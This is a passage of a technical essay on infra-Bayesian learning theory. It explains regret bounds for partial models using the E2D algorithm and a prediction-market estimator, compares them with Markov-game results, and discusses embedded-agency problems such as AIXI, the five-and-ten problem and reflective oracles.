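Researchers studying adversarial environments more often compare the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight, which is the policy that would have earned the most if the environment had behaved in each episode exactly as it did. This standard is higher than the maximin value, and in some problems no agent can come close to it in a reasonable time.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved this for games in which the agent sees the states and its own rewards but not its opponent's moves. Robust decision processes are games of this kind, with Murphy as the opponent. For episodes of $H$ steps, there is a game in which any agent's regret against the best policy in hindsight after $K$ episodes is at least of the order of

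$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\, K\}.$$

The proof uses a combination lock. Suppose that at each step a lamp is on or off and the robot pulls one of two levers. Each step has a correct lever, which is the same in every episode except that it switches when the lamp is on. The robot gets the high reward at the end only if all its pulls were correct. The opponent turns the lamp on and off at random, so the robot can't tell from the lamp whether it has already made a mistake. It can only try whole combinations. With 20 steps there are 1,048,576 of them, so a robot that tries 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of finding the right one. The best policy in hindsight uses the right combination from the start.

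The maximin value avoids this result, as Appel and Kosoy point out. The opponent in the lock game could withhold the high reward altogether, so the game's maximin value is low and a robot that never opens the lock has low regret. But the robot is no better at opening locks. If its list contained a separate model for each combination, in which that combination always earns the high reward, the robot would again have to search through a million combinations to achieve low regret against all of them.

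Some benchmarks fall between these extremes. In *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculate a maximin value that limits the opponent, in each state, to the ways of playing he used there in some episode. This value equals the best result in hindsight if he never changes his policy, and falls to the ordinary maximin value if he uses everything available to him. They prove that an agent's average regret against this benchmark can go to zero, although their algorithm needs an impractical amount of computation.

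Liu and colleagues also note that Appel and Kosoy's benchmark is weaker than theirs but allows a stronger adversary, who can respond to the agent's actual move. Suppose the engineer places a token behind one of two levers. If he must place it before the robot pulls, the robot can guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin. If he can place it afterwards, the robot can guarantee nothing, so the benchmark is 0.

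### One bound for every law, or an average

With many laws on the list, one can ask for a *uniform* bound, a single number that the regret never exceeds under any of them. One can also give each law $\Lambda_i$ a prior weight $w_i$ and bound the *prior-weighted* regret,

$$\sum_i w_i \,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \Lambda_i).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so if the total is at most $\varepsilon$, the regret under law $i$ is at most $\varepsilon / w_i$. A weighted regret of 0.001 limits the regret to 0.01 under a law with weight 0.1, but gives no useful limit under a law with weight 0.001. A weighted bound suits lists with no limit on how complex a law can be, because complex laws usually take longer to learn and a uniform bound may not exist.

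In the limit of perfect patience, the two standards agree more closely. If the laws can be listed and all have positive weight, the weighted regret goes to zero exactly when the regret under each law does. This is because finitely many laws carry almost all the weight, and the rest can't add much when regret is at most 1. So a policy with the best prior-weighted lower expectation learns any such list that can be learned.

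Readers of Gelb's essays found it odd that an agent unable to assign probabilities within a law could assign them to the laws themselves. Kosoy answered that the weights can express how much regret the agent will tolerate under each law, with more allowed for complex ones. This seems like the better reading, since several laws can be true at once, in which case their weights can't be the probabilities of competing possibilities. Kosoy added that one could use a credal set of priors over the laws, which includes uniform and prior-weighted regret as special cases.

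Pathak, one of the readers, had expected a simpler definition that would keep ordinary environments and ordinary regret, and use a credal set only for the prior over environments. The agent would try to keep its average regret low under every prior in the set. If the set contains only one prior, this is the usual Bayesian regret, and if it contains all possible priors, it is worst-case regret.

Kosoy objected that this doesn't address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed. For example, the robot might earn 1 for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence whose even bits are all 0 and whose odd bits come from a weather simulation. If its list contains only environments it can compute, the true one is missing, whatever prior it uses. If the list contains every sequence with even bits of 0, the true one is there, but ordinary regret compares the robot with a rival who knows all the odd bits.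 A robot that always predicts 0 could fall short of that rival by 1/2 per step, and it can't learn to predict the simulation. The law "every even bit is 0" has a maximin value of 1/2 if the odd bits may be anything, including the opposite of each prediction, and the robot that always predicts 0 has no regret against this law.

### Does a true law replace a true hypothesis?

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents infra-Bayesianism as a theory for environments that are not on the agent's list. But one of the agent's laws must still be true of the environment. Regret against a model covers only environments consistent with that model, so the bound gives no guarantee in an environment that violates every useful law the agent has.

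Appel and Kosoy claim more modestly that realizability becomes "much weaker and more realistic." In one of their examples, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the behavior of the people around it requires a set of distributions. They also compare their approach with bounds that allow a slightly false model and add a penalty for its distance from the truth. Such bounds typically require the model to be nearly right in every state, but real approximations often fail outside certain regions. A law can be precise where the approximation is good and allow anything elsewhere.

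Kosoy expects that the agent's list will probably contain a useful law that describes the truth coarsely, as the two-state model describes the tigers. One could build such a list by starting with a prior over hypotheses too complex to use and replacing each hypothesis with a simpler law that the hypothesis satisfies. This explains how a true law could get onto the list, but it doesn't show whether that law would be informative enough to be useful. In the tiger example, someone had to know which differences between detailed states could be ignored.

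Matolcsi's comparison with ordinary learning theory supports the claim that laws are an improvement. When the lamp was on at the steps divisible by a square larger than 1, one law about multiples of 4 and 9 was enough to keep a low-regret robot from pressing its useless button forever. Without such laws, a robot can press the button forever and still have low regret in every environment with finitely many hidden states, because the lamp's pattern is extremely unlikely in each of them.

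But ordinary Bayesians can also learn regularities without a true hypothesis. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about Solomonoff's predictor. If every even bit is 0, the predictor's probability for 0 on the even bits approaches 1, even if no program could generate the odd bits. Nobody knows whether the corresponding result holds when the even bits are random with a fixed bias. The theorem also covers only prediction, and Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, so the theorem doesn't give a usable agent the same guarantee.

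Agents that act face a further danger, which Matolcsi illustrates with Morse code. Suppose the lamp flashes a message saying that if the robot keeps pressing its useless button until a certain step, the lamp will then stay on for a long time. The robot obeys, the reward doesn't come, and a new message names a later step. If the robot's prior favors hypotheses in which such messages are true, and Morse code is very unlikely under the others, it will obey again and again. It stops only when the promised reward is too distant to be worth pressing the button for. However patient the robot is, by then a substantial fraction of its effective lifetime has passed. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, and the list is learnable, but the real environment isn't on it.

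An infra-Bayesian agent can make the same mistake. With a similarly strange prior over laws, it would reason that if Murphy were free to control the lamp, he would have kept it off, so some law must be forcing him to send the message and keep the promise. Matolcsi suggests that a prior favoring simple laws might prevent this, but that a simplicity prior might protect an ordinary Bayesian just as well.

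Much therefore depends on whether there is a prior over laws that is rich enough to include good descriptions of the world and simple enough to compute with. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that there is. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation would almost work, and fails only because some problems appear hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Kosoy also cites the success of simple deep learning algorithms in many different fields as a sign that a suitable prior exists. That success is some evidence that a computer can find useful regularities in the world, but a regret bound also requires a law on the list to be true without exception, which good average performance doesn't show.

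## How are regret bounds for partial models proved?

An agent with a true and useful law on its list still has to find out which laws it can rely on while it earns rewards, and each pull of a lever gives it evidence about that lever only. Appel and Kosoy divide the problem between an *estimator*, which predicts the outcome of each action, and a decision rule, which uses the predictions to choose how often to take each action. Separate bounds on the two parts then add up to a bound on regret.

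*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for ordinary models, which give each action a single distribution over outcomes. Appel and Kosoy extend it to partial models, where nature picks each round's distribution from a credal set.

### Measuring how well a partial model fits

Both versions of the theory compare distributions by their *Hellinger distance*. When there are finitely many outcomes, its square is

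$$D_H^2(\mu, \nu) = 1 - \sum_o \sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)}.$$

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. If the robot's estimator gives the left lever a 0.6 chance of paying and a hypothesis gives it 0.7, the squared distance is 0.0055. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards under two distributions differ by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the Hellinger distance, so here they differ by at most 0.105.

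For credal sets, Appel and Kosoy use a one-sided distance from a set $\Psi$ to a set $\Phi$:

$$D_H(\Psi \to \Phi) = \max_{\mu \in \Psi} \min_{\nu \in \Phi} D_H(\mu, \nu).$$

The distance from $\Psi$ to $\Phi$ is zero whenever $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. An estimate of 0.8 therefore has distance zero to the model "left pays with probability at least 0.7," because the model allows 0.8. The distance from the model to the estimate is positive, because the model also allows a probability of 1, whose squared distance from 0.8 is 0.106. The theory needs only the distance from the estimate to the model, since a partial model can be correct even when the truth is more specific.

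### The price of exploring

Suppose the estimator gives the left lever a 0.5 chance of paying and the right lever a 0.4 chance. The robot's list has two models. Under "Left," the left lever pays with probability at least 0.5 and the right lever may do anything. Under "Right," the right lever pays with probability at least 0.8 and the left lever may do anything. If the estimates are correct, the robot should pull left. But if Right is true, always pulling left loses 0.3 per round compared with the model's guarantee, and the robot can discover that the 0.4 estimate is wrong only by pulling right.

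The *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how low an agent can keep its loss when it faces this problem. In the version from *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023), the agent chooses a probability for each action. The coefficient is the lowest expected loss that the agent can guarantee against every model that those probabilities would hardly let it distinguish from its estimates, meaning that the expected squared distance between the model and the estimates is at most $\varepsilon^2$.

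If the robot pulls right with probability $p$, the expected squared distance from its estimates to Right is $0.088p$. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0088, this distance exceeds $\varepsilon^2$ when $p$ is above 0.1, so nature cannot choose Right. Nature can still choose Left, under which the robot loses $0.1p$, or about 0.01 when $p$ is just above 0.1.

This sharp cutoff didn't work for partial models, because Appel and Kosoy could not bound the regret for models that were too far away to count. In their *fuzzy* coefficient, nature instead gives weights to the models, with a total of at most 1. A model at twice the permitted squared distance can still have a weight of 1/2. For a list of models $\mathcal{H}$ and an estimate $\widehat{M}$, the definition is

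$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}, \widehat{M}) = \min_{p} \max_{w} \Big\{ E_{w,p}\big[v(M) - \hat{r}(a)\big] \;:\; E_{w,p}\big[D_H^2(\widehat{M}(a) \to M(a))\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \Big\}.$$

Here $v(M)$ is the model's maximin value, $\hat{r}(a)$ is the estimated reward for action $a$, and $E_{w,p}$ averages over models with weights $w$ and actions with probabilities $p$. The robot's expected loss is now

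$$0.1p + 0.3 \times \frac{0.1}{p}$$

when $p$ is at least 0.1. The best choice is $p = 0.55$, which gives a coefficient of 0.11. The robot explores much more than it did with the sharp cutoff. For smaller values of $\varepsilon$, the coefficient in this example is about $1.2\varepsilon$, and the robot needs to explore less.

The coefficient of the whole list, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})$, is its value for the hardest estimate. Appel and Kosoy prove that there is always a hardest estimate that gives each action a single distribution, so their estimator can make ordinary predictions even though the models are sets.

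### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm, *Estimations to Decisions* or E2D, repeats four steps:

1. The estimator predicts the outcome of every action.
2. The agent finds the action probabilities that achieve the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient, considering only models it has not discarded.
3. It draws an action from these probabilities and passes the outcome to the estimator.
4. It discards every model whose expected squared distances from the estimates now add up to more than a limit $\beta$.

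The limit $\beta$ is the estimator's *inaccuracy bound*. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the total expected squared distance from the estimates to a true model is no more than $\beta$ after $T$ rounds. The estimator also has an *optimism bound* $\alpha$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its estimates overstate the expected rewards of the agent's actions by at most $\alpha$ in total. Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 1 states that if $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}$, the regret against every model on the list satisfies

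$$\mathrm{Reg} \le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}) + \alpha + 2T\delta.$$

The proof splits the agent's loss in each round, compared with a true model $M$, into two parts:

$$v(M) - \text{true reward} = \big(v(M) - \text{estimated reward}\big) + \big(\text{estimated reward} - \text{true reward}\big).$$

The second part of the loss adds up to at most $\alpha$ over all the rounds. For the first part, let the squared distance from the estimate to $M$ be $k\varepsilon^2$. If $k$ is at most 1, nature could have given $M$ a weight of 1, so this part is at most the coefficient. If $k$ is larger, nature could have given $M$ a weight of $1/k$, so this part is at most $k$ times the coefficient. Either way, it is at most $(1 + k)$ times the coefficient. The squared distances add up to at most $\beta = T\varepsilon^2$, so the values of $k$ add up to at most $T$, and the first part adds up to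 at most $2T$ times the coefficient.

The remaining term, $2T\delta$, covers the possibility that one of the estimator's two bounds fails. This happens with probability at most $2\delta$, and the agent loses at most 1 per round.

### Accurate but too optimistic

With ordinary models, the optimism bound follows from the inaccuracy bound, because a prediction close to the true distribution can't overstate the reward by much. With partial models, a prediction can have distance zero to a true model and still be too high. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a lever's reward is at least 0.7 under a true model. The actual reward is 0.8, but the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The inaccuracy is zero because 0.9 is consistent with the model.

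An agent can lose a lot of reward this way. If the same model guarantees 0.85 from another lever, a robot that expects 0.9 from the first lever will always pull it and get 0.8. After a million rounds, the robot is 50,000 tokens below the model's guarantee, even though all its predictions were consistent with the model.

Predicting the average of past outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Consider a lever that pays on every one of the first 500,000 pulls and never again. The average is still 1/2 after a million pulls, and by then the predictions have overstated the rewards by about 347,000 tokens in total. If the lever pays for only the first half of a run, the total error grows in proportion to the length of the run, which makes the bound in Theorem 1 useless.

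### A prediction market with a pessimist

Appel and Kosoy's *robust universal estimator* avoids this by simulating a prediction market. The idea comes partly from logical induction, a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. The market has one bettor for each model on the list. A pessimistic bettor bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. Another bettor, with a tiny share of the wealth, treats all outcomes as equally likely, so the market never gives any outcome zero probability.

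Suppose the market gives the left lever a 0.6 chance of paying. The bettor for "left pays with probability at least 0.7" compares this with the closest chance that its model allows, 0.7. If a token drops, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

$$\sqrt{0.7/0.6} + 0.0055 = 1.086,$$

and if no token drops, by

$$\sqrt{0.3/0.4} + 0.0055 = 0.872.$$

The added 0.0055 is the squared distance between the two predictions. If the market's prediction of 0.6 is correct, the bettor's wealth stays the same on average. If the chance is 0.7 or more, the bettor's wealth grows by at least 1.6% per pull in the long run. When the market's prediction is at least 0.7, the bettor doesn't bet.

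Each round multiplies the pessimist's wealth by $1 + c\,(\text{predicted reward} - \text{actual reward})$, where $c = \sqrt{\ln 2 / T}$. For a million rounds, $c$ is only about 0.0008, but small, steady profits compound. If the market kept predicting 0.9 for a lever that pays 0.8, and the robot kept pulling that lever, the pessimist's wealth would double about every 8,300 rounds. The pessimist starts with half of all the wealth, so the error can't last much longer than that.

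For each action, the market chooses the prediction $\mu$ that minimizes

$$\sum_M 2\,w_M\, D_H^2(\mu \to M(a)) + w_{\text{pess}}\; c\; E_\mu[r],$$

where the weights are the bettors' shares of the wealth, and the sum includes the bettor that treats all outcomes as equally likely. At the minimum, the gains and losses of the bettors cancel exactly, whatever outcome occurs, so the total wealth never changes. If the pessimist had half the wealth and the bettor for "at least 0.7" had the other half, every prediction from 0.7 upwards would satisfy the bettor for the model. The pessimist's term would then pull the prediction down to just below 0.7.

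The bounds on the estimator follow because no bettor can own more than all the wealth. On a list of $n$ models, the bettor for a true model starts with a share of $1/(2n)$, so its wealth can grow by a factor of $2n$ at most. Each round adds, on average, at least the expected squared distance to the logarithm of its wealth. Apart from luck, the squared distances therefore can't add up to more than $\ln(2n)$. The same reasoning about the pessimist, whose wealth can only double, limits the estimator's optimism. Theorem 2 gives the bounds, including an allowance for luck:

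$$\beta \le \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}, \qquad \alpha \le \sqrt{T}\left(2\sqrt{\ln 2} + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right).$$

(The second bound holds from the third round on, in the limit where the share of the extra bettor goes to zero.)

The proof requires a model's set of distributions to be convex, because the bettor for a true model has to profit whichever distribution nature picks from the set. Suppose a model allowed only the chances 0.2 and 0.8, and the market predicted 0.45. The closest allowed chance is 0.2, so the bettor would bet against a token and lose its money if nature picked 0.8. In a convex set, moving from the closest member toward any other member never brings you nearer to the market's prediction, so the bet is profitable whichever member nature picks.

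To see how large the regret bound is, take a million rounds, 1,000 models, $\delta = 0.001$, and a list whose coefficient equals $\varepsilon$. Then $\beta$ is $\ln(2{,}000{,}000)$, or about 14.5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0038. The three terms of Theorem 1 are about

$$7{,}600 + 5{,}400 + 2{,}000 = 15{,}000,$$

or 0.015 per round. For 10,000 rounds, the same calculation gives 0.13 per round. The number of models matters much less than the number of rounds. With a million models instead of 1,000, the bound for a million rounds rises only to about 16,600, provided that the coefficient stays the same.

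Many lists of models are infinite, so the market can't have a bettor for every model. Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many models that come close to all the others, and enlarge the chosen models' credal sets to include every distribution within a small distance. If a model on the original list is true, the enlarged version of the chosen model nearest to it is also true, and the market works as before. This wouldn't work if each model were a single distribution, because a distribution that is only close to the true one is false.

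### A lower bound that leaves a gap

The coefficient also gives a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm. For ordinary models, it therefore measures how hard a problem is as well as guiding exploration, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) emphasizes. Appel and Kosoy prove a similar lower bound for partial models, but it is much weaker.

The proof of the lower bound starts with the most difficult estimate and treats it as an environment. For each model on the list, it then takes the environment allowed by the model that is closest to this estimate. If the agent can't tell that environment from the estimate within $T$ rounds, it has to behave almost the same in both, and it loses reward under at least one model. Small differences between environments become easier to detect over more rounds, so the proof has to use a smaller $\varepsilon$ than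 the upper bound does, and the coefficient is lower at that value.

The table gives the results for three rates at which the coefficient might shrink. It leaves out constants, logarithms, and the cost of estimation.

| Coefficient | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | does not apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

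In the second case, the upper bound uses the coefficient at about $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$, while the lower bound uses it at about $1/T$. After a million rounds, the best possible regret could be between roughly 1,000 and 32,000.

The two bounds still settle a coarser question. Call a list *power-law learnable* if some algorithm keeps its regret against every model below a constant times $T^q$, for some $q$ below 1. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and the list has an estimator whose two bounds grow more slowly than $T$ in the same sense, then E2D achieves this. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm does. The gap between the bounds affects which exponent is possible, but not whether there is one below 1. (A coefficient that kept switching between fast and slow decline could escape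 both results.)

A list can fail this test and still be learnable in the weaker sense that the average regret goes to zero. If a finite list had a coefficient of $1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, for example, Theorem 1 would bound the average regret by roughly $4/\ln T$. This bound goes to zero, but it is still about 0.29 after a million rounds.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives a sharper classification for a simpler problem without actions or rewards. The learner may predict several labels at once, and its hypotheses may also allow several labels. A prediction is correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, if the true hypothesis allows only red or blue, predicting "red or green" is a mistake even when red comes up. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over $N$ rounds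 is either constant, proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, or proportional to $N$. Appel and Kosoy's bounds, by contrast, allow many different exponents.

### Linear bandits

Appel and Kosoy apply their theorems to two kinds of problem. The first is the *robust linear bandit*, which Kosoy studied earlier in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. An unknown list of $Z$ numbers determines $W$ linear equations for each action, and nature may pick any distribution over outcomes that satisfies the equations.

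For example, a lever might drop a red token worth 1, a green token worth 1/2 or a blue token worth 0. A hypothesis might specify only that red tokens are three times as common as blue ones. This guarantees an average of at least 1/2, because the worst case is that every token is green. If red tokens are only a third as common as blue ones, the worst case is that no tokens are green, and the guarantee falls to 1/4. The robot can learn the ratio and use the guarantee without knowing how common green tokens will be.

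Kosoy's earlier regret bound grew as $Z^2\sqrt{WT}$, times a factor that depends on the geometry of the equations. Appel and Kosoy reduce $Z^2$ to $Z$, which matches the usual result for ordinary linear bandits. One factor of $\sqrt{Z}$ comes from the coefficient and another from the estimator, because a list with more dimensions needs more models to cover it. The number of actions and outcomes doesn't affect the rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is 20 times smaller when $Z = 20$, and the number of rounds needed for a given average regret falls by a factor of 400.

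### Robust decision processes

The second application is the robust Markov decision process, here with both rewards and next states uncertain. The agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Each episode counts as one round, in which the agent's "action" is a whole policy.

The list of all such processes is too large for the estimator, but an agent can achieve a process's maximin value without knowing everything about the process. For each step and state, it needs only one recommended action and a lower bound on the expected sum of the next reward and a score for the next state. In the tiger example, the rule for the fourth year could be that paying for the anti-poaching measures brings at least 1.84 in expectation, counting 0.9 for the current year and a score of 1 if the tigers survive it. The rule doesn't restrict the consequences of other actions. Appel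 and Kosoy prove that every process on their list has a simplified version of this kind, which is true whenever the original is true. Low regret against the simplified version implies low regret against the original.

The simplified models contain a score for each next state at each of the $HS$ combinations of step and state, or about $HS^2$ unknown numbers. This makes $\beta$ roughly $HS^2$, up to logarithms. The coefficient is at most about $\sqrt{HSA}\,\varepsilon$, so Theorem 1 gives a regret of about

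$$T \times \sqrt{HSA} \times \sqrt{\frac{HS^2}{T}} = H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

The best earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues, was $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. This comparison makes the new bound look better than it is. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so an episode can bring a total of $H$. Appel and Kosoy assume that nature has at least one way to behave under which the expected reward for the rest of an episode never exceeds 1. Without the extra factor of $H$ that comes from this difference, the earlier bound is $H(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. The new bound is smaller if

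$$S^{3/2}A^{1/2}T^{1/2} < S^{1/3}A^{1/3}T^{2/3}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad T > S^7A.$$

With 10 states and 2 actions, this takes more than 20 million episodes. If the extra factor were kept and episodes had 10 steps, the threshold would seem to be only 20 episodes. These figures are rough because they ignore constants and logarithms, but they show that the improvement applies to very long runs or very small problems.

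The new bound also uses a lower benchmark than Tian and colleagues' bound, since nature can respond to the agent's actual move.

### What the algorithms cost to run

Neither of Appel and Kosoy's new bounds comes with a practical algorithm. A decision process with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, and E2D has to find the best probabilities over policies in every episode. The general estimator needs a separate bettor for every model. The theorems therefore bound the experience an agent needs, but not the computation. This is a serious limitation for a theory of agents too small to model their world.

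Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm for robust decision processes can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, with a factor polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $A$. They mention an algorithm that does so when the agent can see its opponent's moves, but an agent in a robust decision process sees only the results of nature's choices.

Tian and colleagues' efficient algorithm keeps one estimate of future reward for each step and state and updates it after every visit. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyzed a related algorithm that restarts its learning from time to time. Its regret after $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{K}$ if the opponent never changes its policy, but $K^{2/3}$ in the worst case.

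In their later paper on near-optimal regret, Liu and colleagues proved that this restarting algorithm can't do better than $K^{2/3}$ regret in the worst case with any fixed restart schedule. The reason is again that averages of past outcomes can be too optimistic. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. The running average never falls below 0.99, so it overstates the total reward of the last 10,000 episodes by more than 9,900. The agent could react faster by averaging over only the last $W$ episodes, but its estimates would then be noisier. Slow reactions add about $W$ to the regret, and noise adds about $K/\sqrt{W}$. The best compromise is $W = K^{2/3}$, which makes both terms about $K^{2/3}$.

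The later paper also presents an algorithm whose regret against any opponent is at most about $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, where $S$ counts the states of all the steps together and an episode can bring a loss of up to $H$. Liu and colleagues believe it is the first algorithm to achieve $\sqrt{K}$ regret against any opponent when the benchmark is the value of a game with simultaneous moves. If each step has $S$ states of its own, with $S$ counted as Appel and Kosoy count it, and no step brings a reward above $1/H$, the bound is again $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$. This is lower than their $H\sqrt{S^3AK}$ when $S$ is greater than the number of steps, even though the benchmark is higher.

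The algorithm avoids the slow averages by keeping a collection of tables, each with a guess at the future loss from every state, and learning which tables to rely on. This makes it impractical because there can be up to $(HK+1)^S$ tables, where $S$ again counts the states of all steps. For a million episodes of 10 steps with 2 states each, that is about $10^{140}$ tables.

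## How can an agent model itself as part of the world?

The regret bounds treat the agent's choice of policy as an input that the world receives from outside. None of the models describes the program that makes the choice, although a physical robot runs that program on a chip in the same room as the levers. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, leaves itself out in the same way, and its definition shows where. At step $k$, AIXI takes the action

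$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer and $m$ is the last step. The sum on the right covers every program $q$ that would return these observations and rewards in response to these actions, and weights each program according to its length $\ell(q)$, as in Solomonoff's universal prior. The rest of the formula alternates between averaging over what the environment might return and choosing AIXI's best action.

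The maxima assume that AIXI will still be choosing at every later step. An environment in its prior can ignore AIXI's later actions, but it can't change them. Suppose two levers pay one token with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and ten pulls remain. A button pays one token and rewires the robot so that it always pulls the worse lever. A robot that knows the levers' probabilities but plans like AIXI expects $1 + 8 = 9$ tokens if it presses the button and 8 if it doesn't. It therefore presses the button, and it averages only $1 + 2 = 3$ tokens because all ten pulls go to the worse lever.

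### Joint AIXI

The most direct repair is to make the prior cover the agent's actions too. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies such an agent, *joint AIXI*, which applies the universal prior to the whole history. Each hypothesis predicts what the robot will do as well as what it will see. When the robot pulls left, joint AIXI gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted this. It therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world, as evidential decision theory recommends.

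But joint AIXI, like AIXI, has no hypothesis that describes a world containing it. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about its actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. Suppose a light comes on exactly when the robot pulls left. For some sequences of pulls, joint AIXI never fully learns this rule, because the probability it gives to the light's actual behavior keeps dropping more than a fixed amount below 1. AIXI does learn the rule, because its prior takes the actions as given and predicts only the light.

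The failure occurs because the probabilities in the universal prior can add up to less than 1. Joint AIXI might give "on" a probability of 0.6 and "off" almost none, and leave the rest for the possibility that the history ends. If it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. This follows from a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predictable bits in an otherwise unpredictable sequence. It is not known whether rescaling also works in random environments, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make its predictions fail. The negative result therefore shows a weakness in its predictions, but not that the agent would do badly.

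Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 and defined an agent as a collection of bits inside the computation of the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

### The five-and-ten problem

Even an agent with a perfect model of itself can have trouble using it. In the *five-and-ten problem*, which Demski and Garrabrant describe, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of the world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get $x$, and if I take the ten, I get $y$." It takes the five if it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the ten.

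If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the five, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0."

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof. Then the agent finds such a proof and takes the five.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
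3. Therefore, if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The agent's logical system can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$.

So $P$ has a proof, and the agent acts on it. Thinking longer won't reveal a mistake, because $P$ is true. A Bayesian agent that is certain it will take the five has a related problem. It can't calculate the expected reward of taking the ten, because that requires dividing by the probability that it takes the ten, which is zero.

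The agent could instead look for the shortest proofs first and act on them. It would then take the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the world's code in a more complicated but equivalent form, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes. Uncertainty about the hardware doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can apply the same reasoning to that case.

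A more promising repair is for the agent to take each action occasionally, at moments it can't foresee, so that it sometimes takes the ten and sees what happens. But this teaches the agent only what follows when it acts unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft, so the agent learns that stealing is harmless. If it then adopted a policy of stealing, the interviewer would foresee this and not hire it.

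Demski and Garrabrant point out that people easily choose a ten-dollar bill over a five, but we have no theory of how an agent that is part of the world should work out what would happen if it acted differently. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will take the five.

### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from a different problem, which arises when programs predict one another. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that predicts the other by running its code, neither program ever finishes. A device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs wouldn't help, because it couldn't in general predict programs that use the device.

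A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may use the same oracle. A program submits a description of some program $M$, which outputs 0 or 1, and a number $p$, to find out whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above $1/2$, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $x$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1 - x$.

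- If $1 - x$ is above $1/2$, the oracle must answer yes, so $x = 1$ and $1 - x = 0$, a contradiction.
- If $1 - x$ is below $1/2$, the oracle must answer no, so $x = 0$ and $1 - x = 1$, also a contradiction.
- If $x = 1/2$, the program outputs 1 half the time and the oracle is free to answer at random, so everything is consistent.

If the program asks about 0.7 instead of $1/2$, the same argument gives $x = 0.3$.

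A similar robot made every card that stated its probability of pulling left wrong, because it could read the number exactly. With a reflective oracle, a program can narrow down a probability to any precision by asking about different values of $p$. But the oracle's answer is random at the exact value, so the program can't reliably do the opposite. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies the conditions for all such programs at once.

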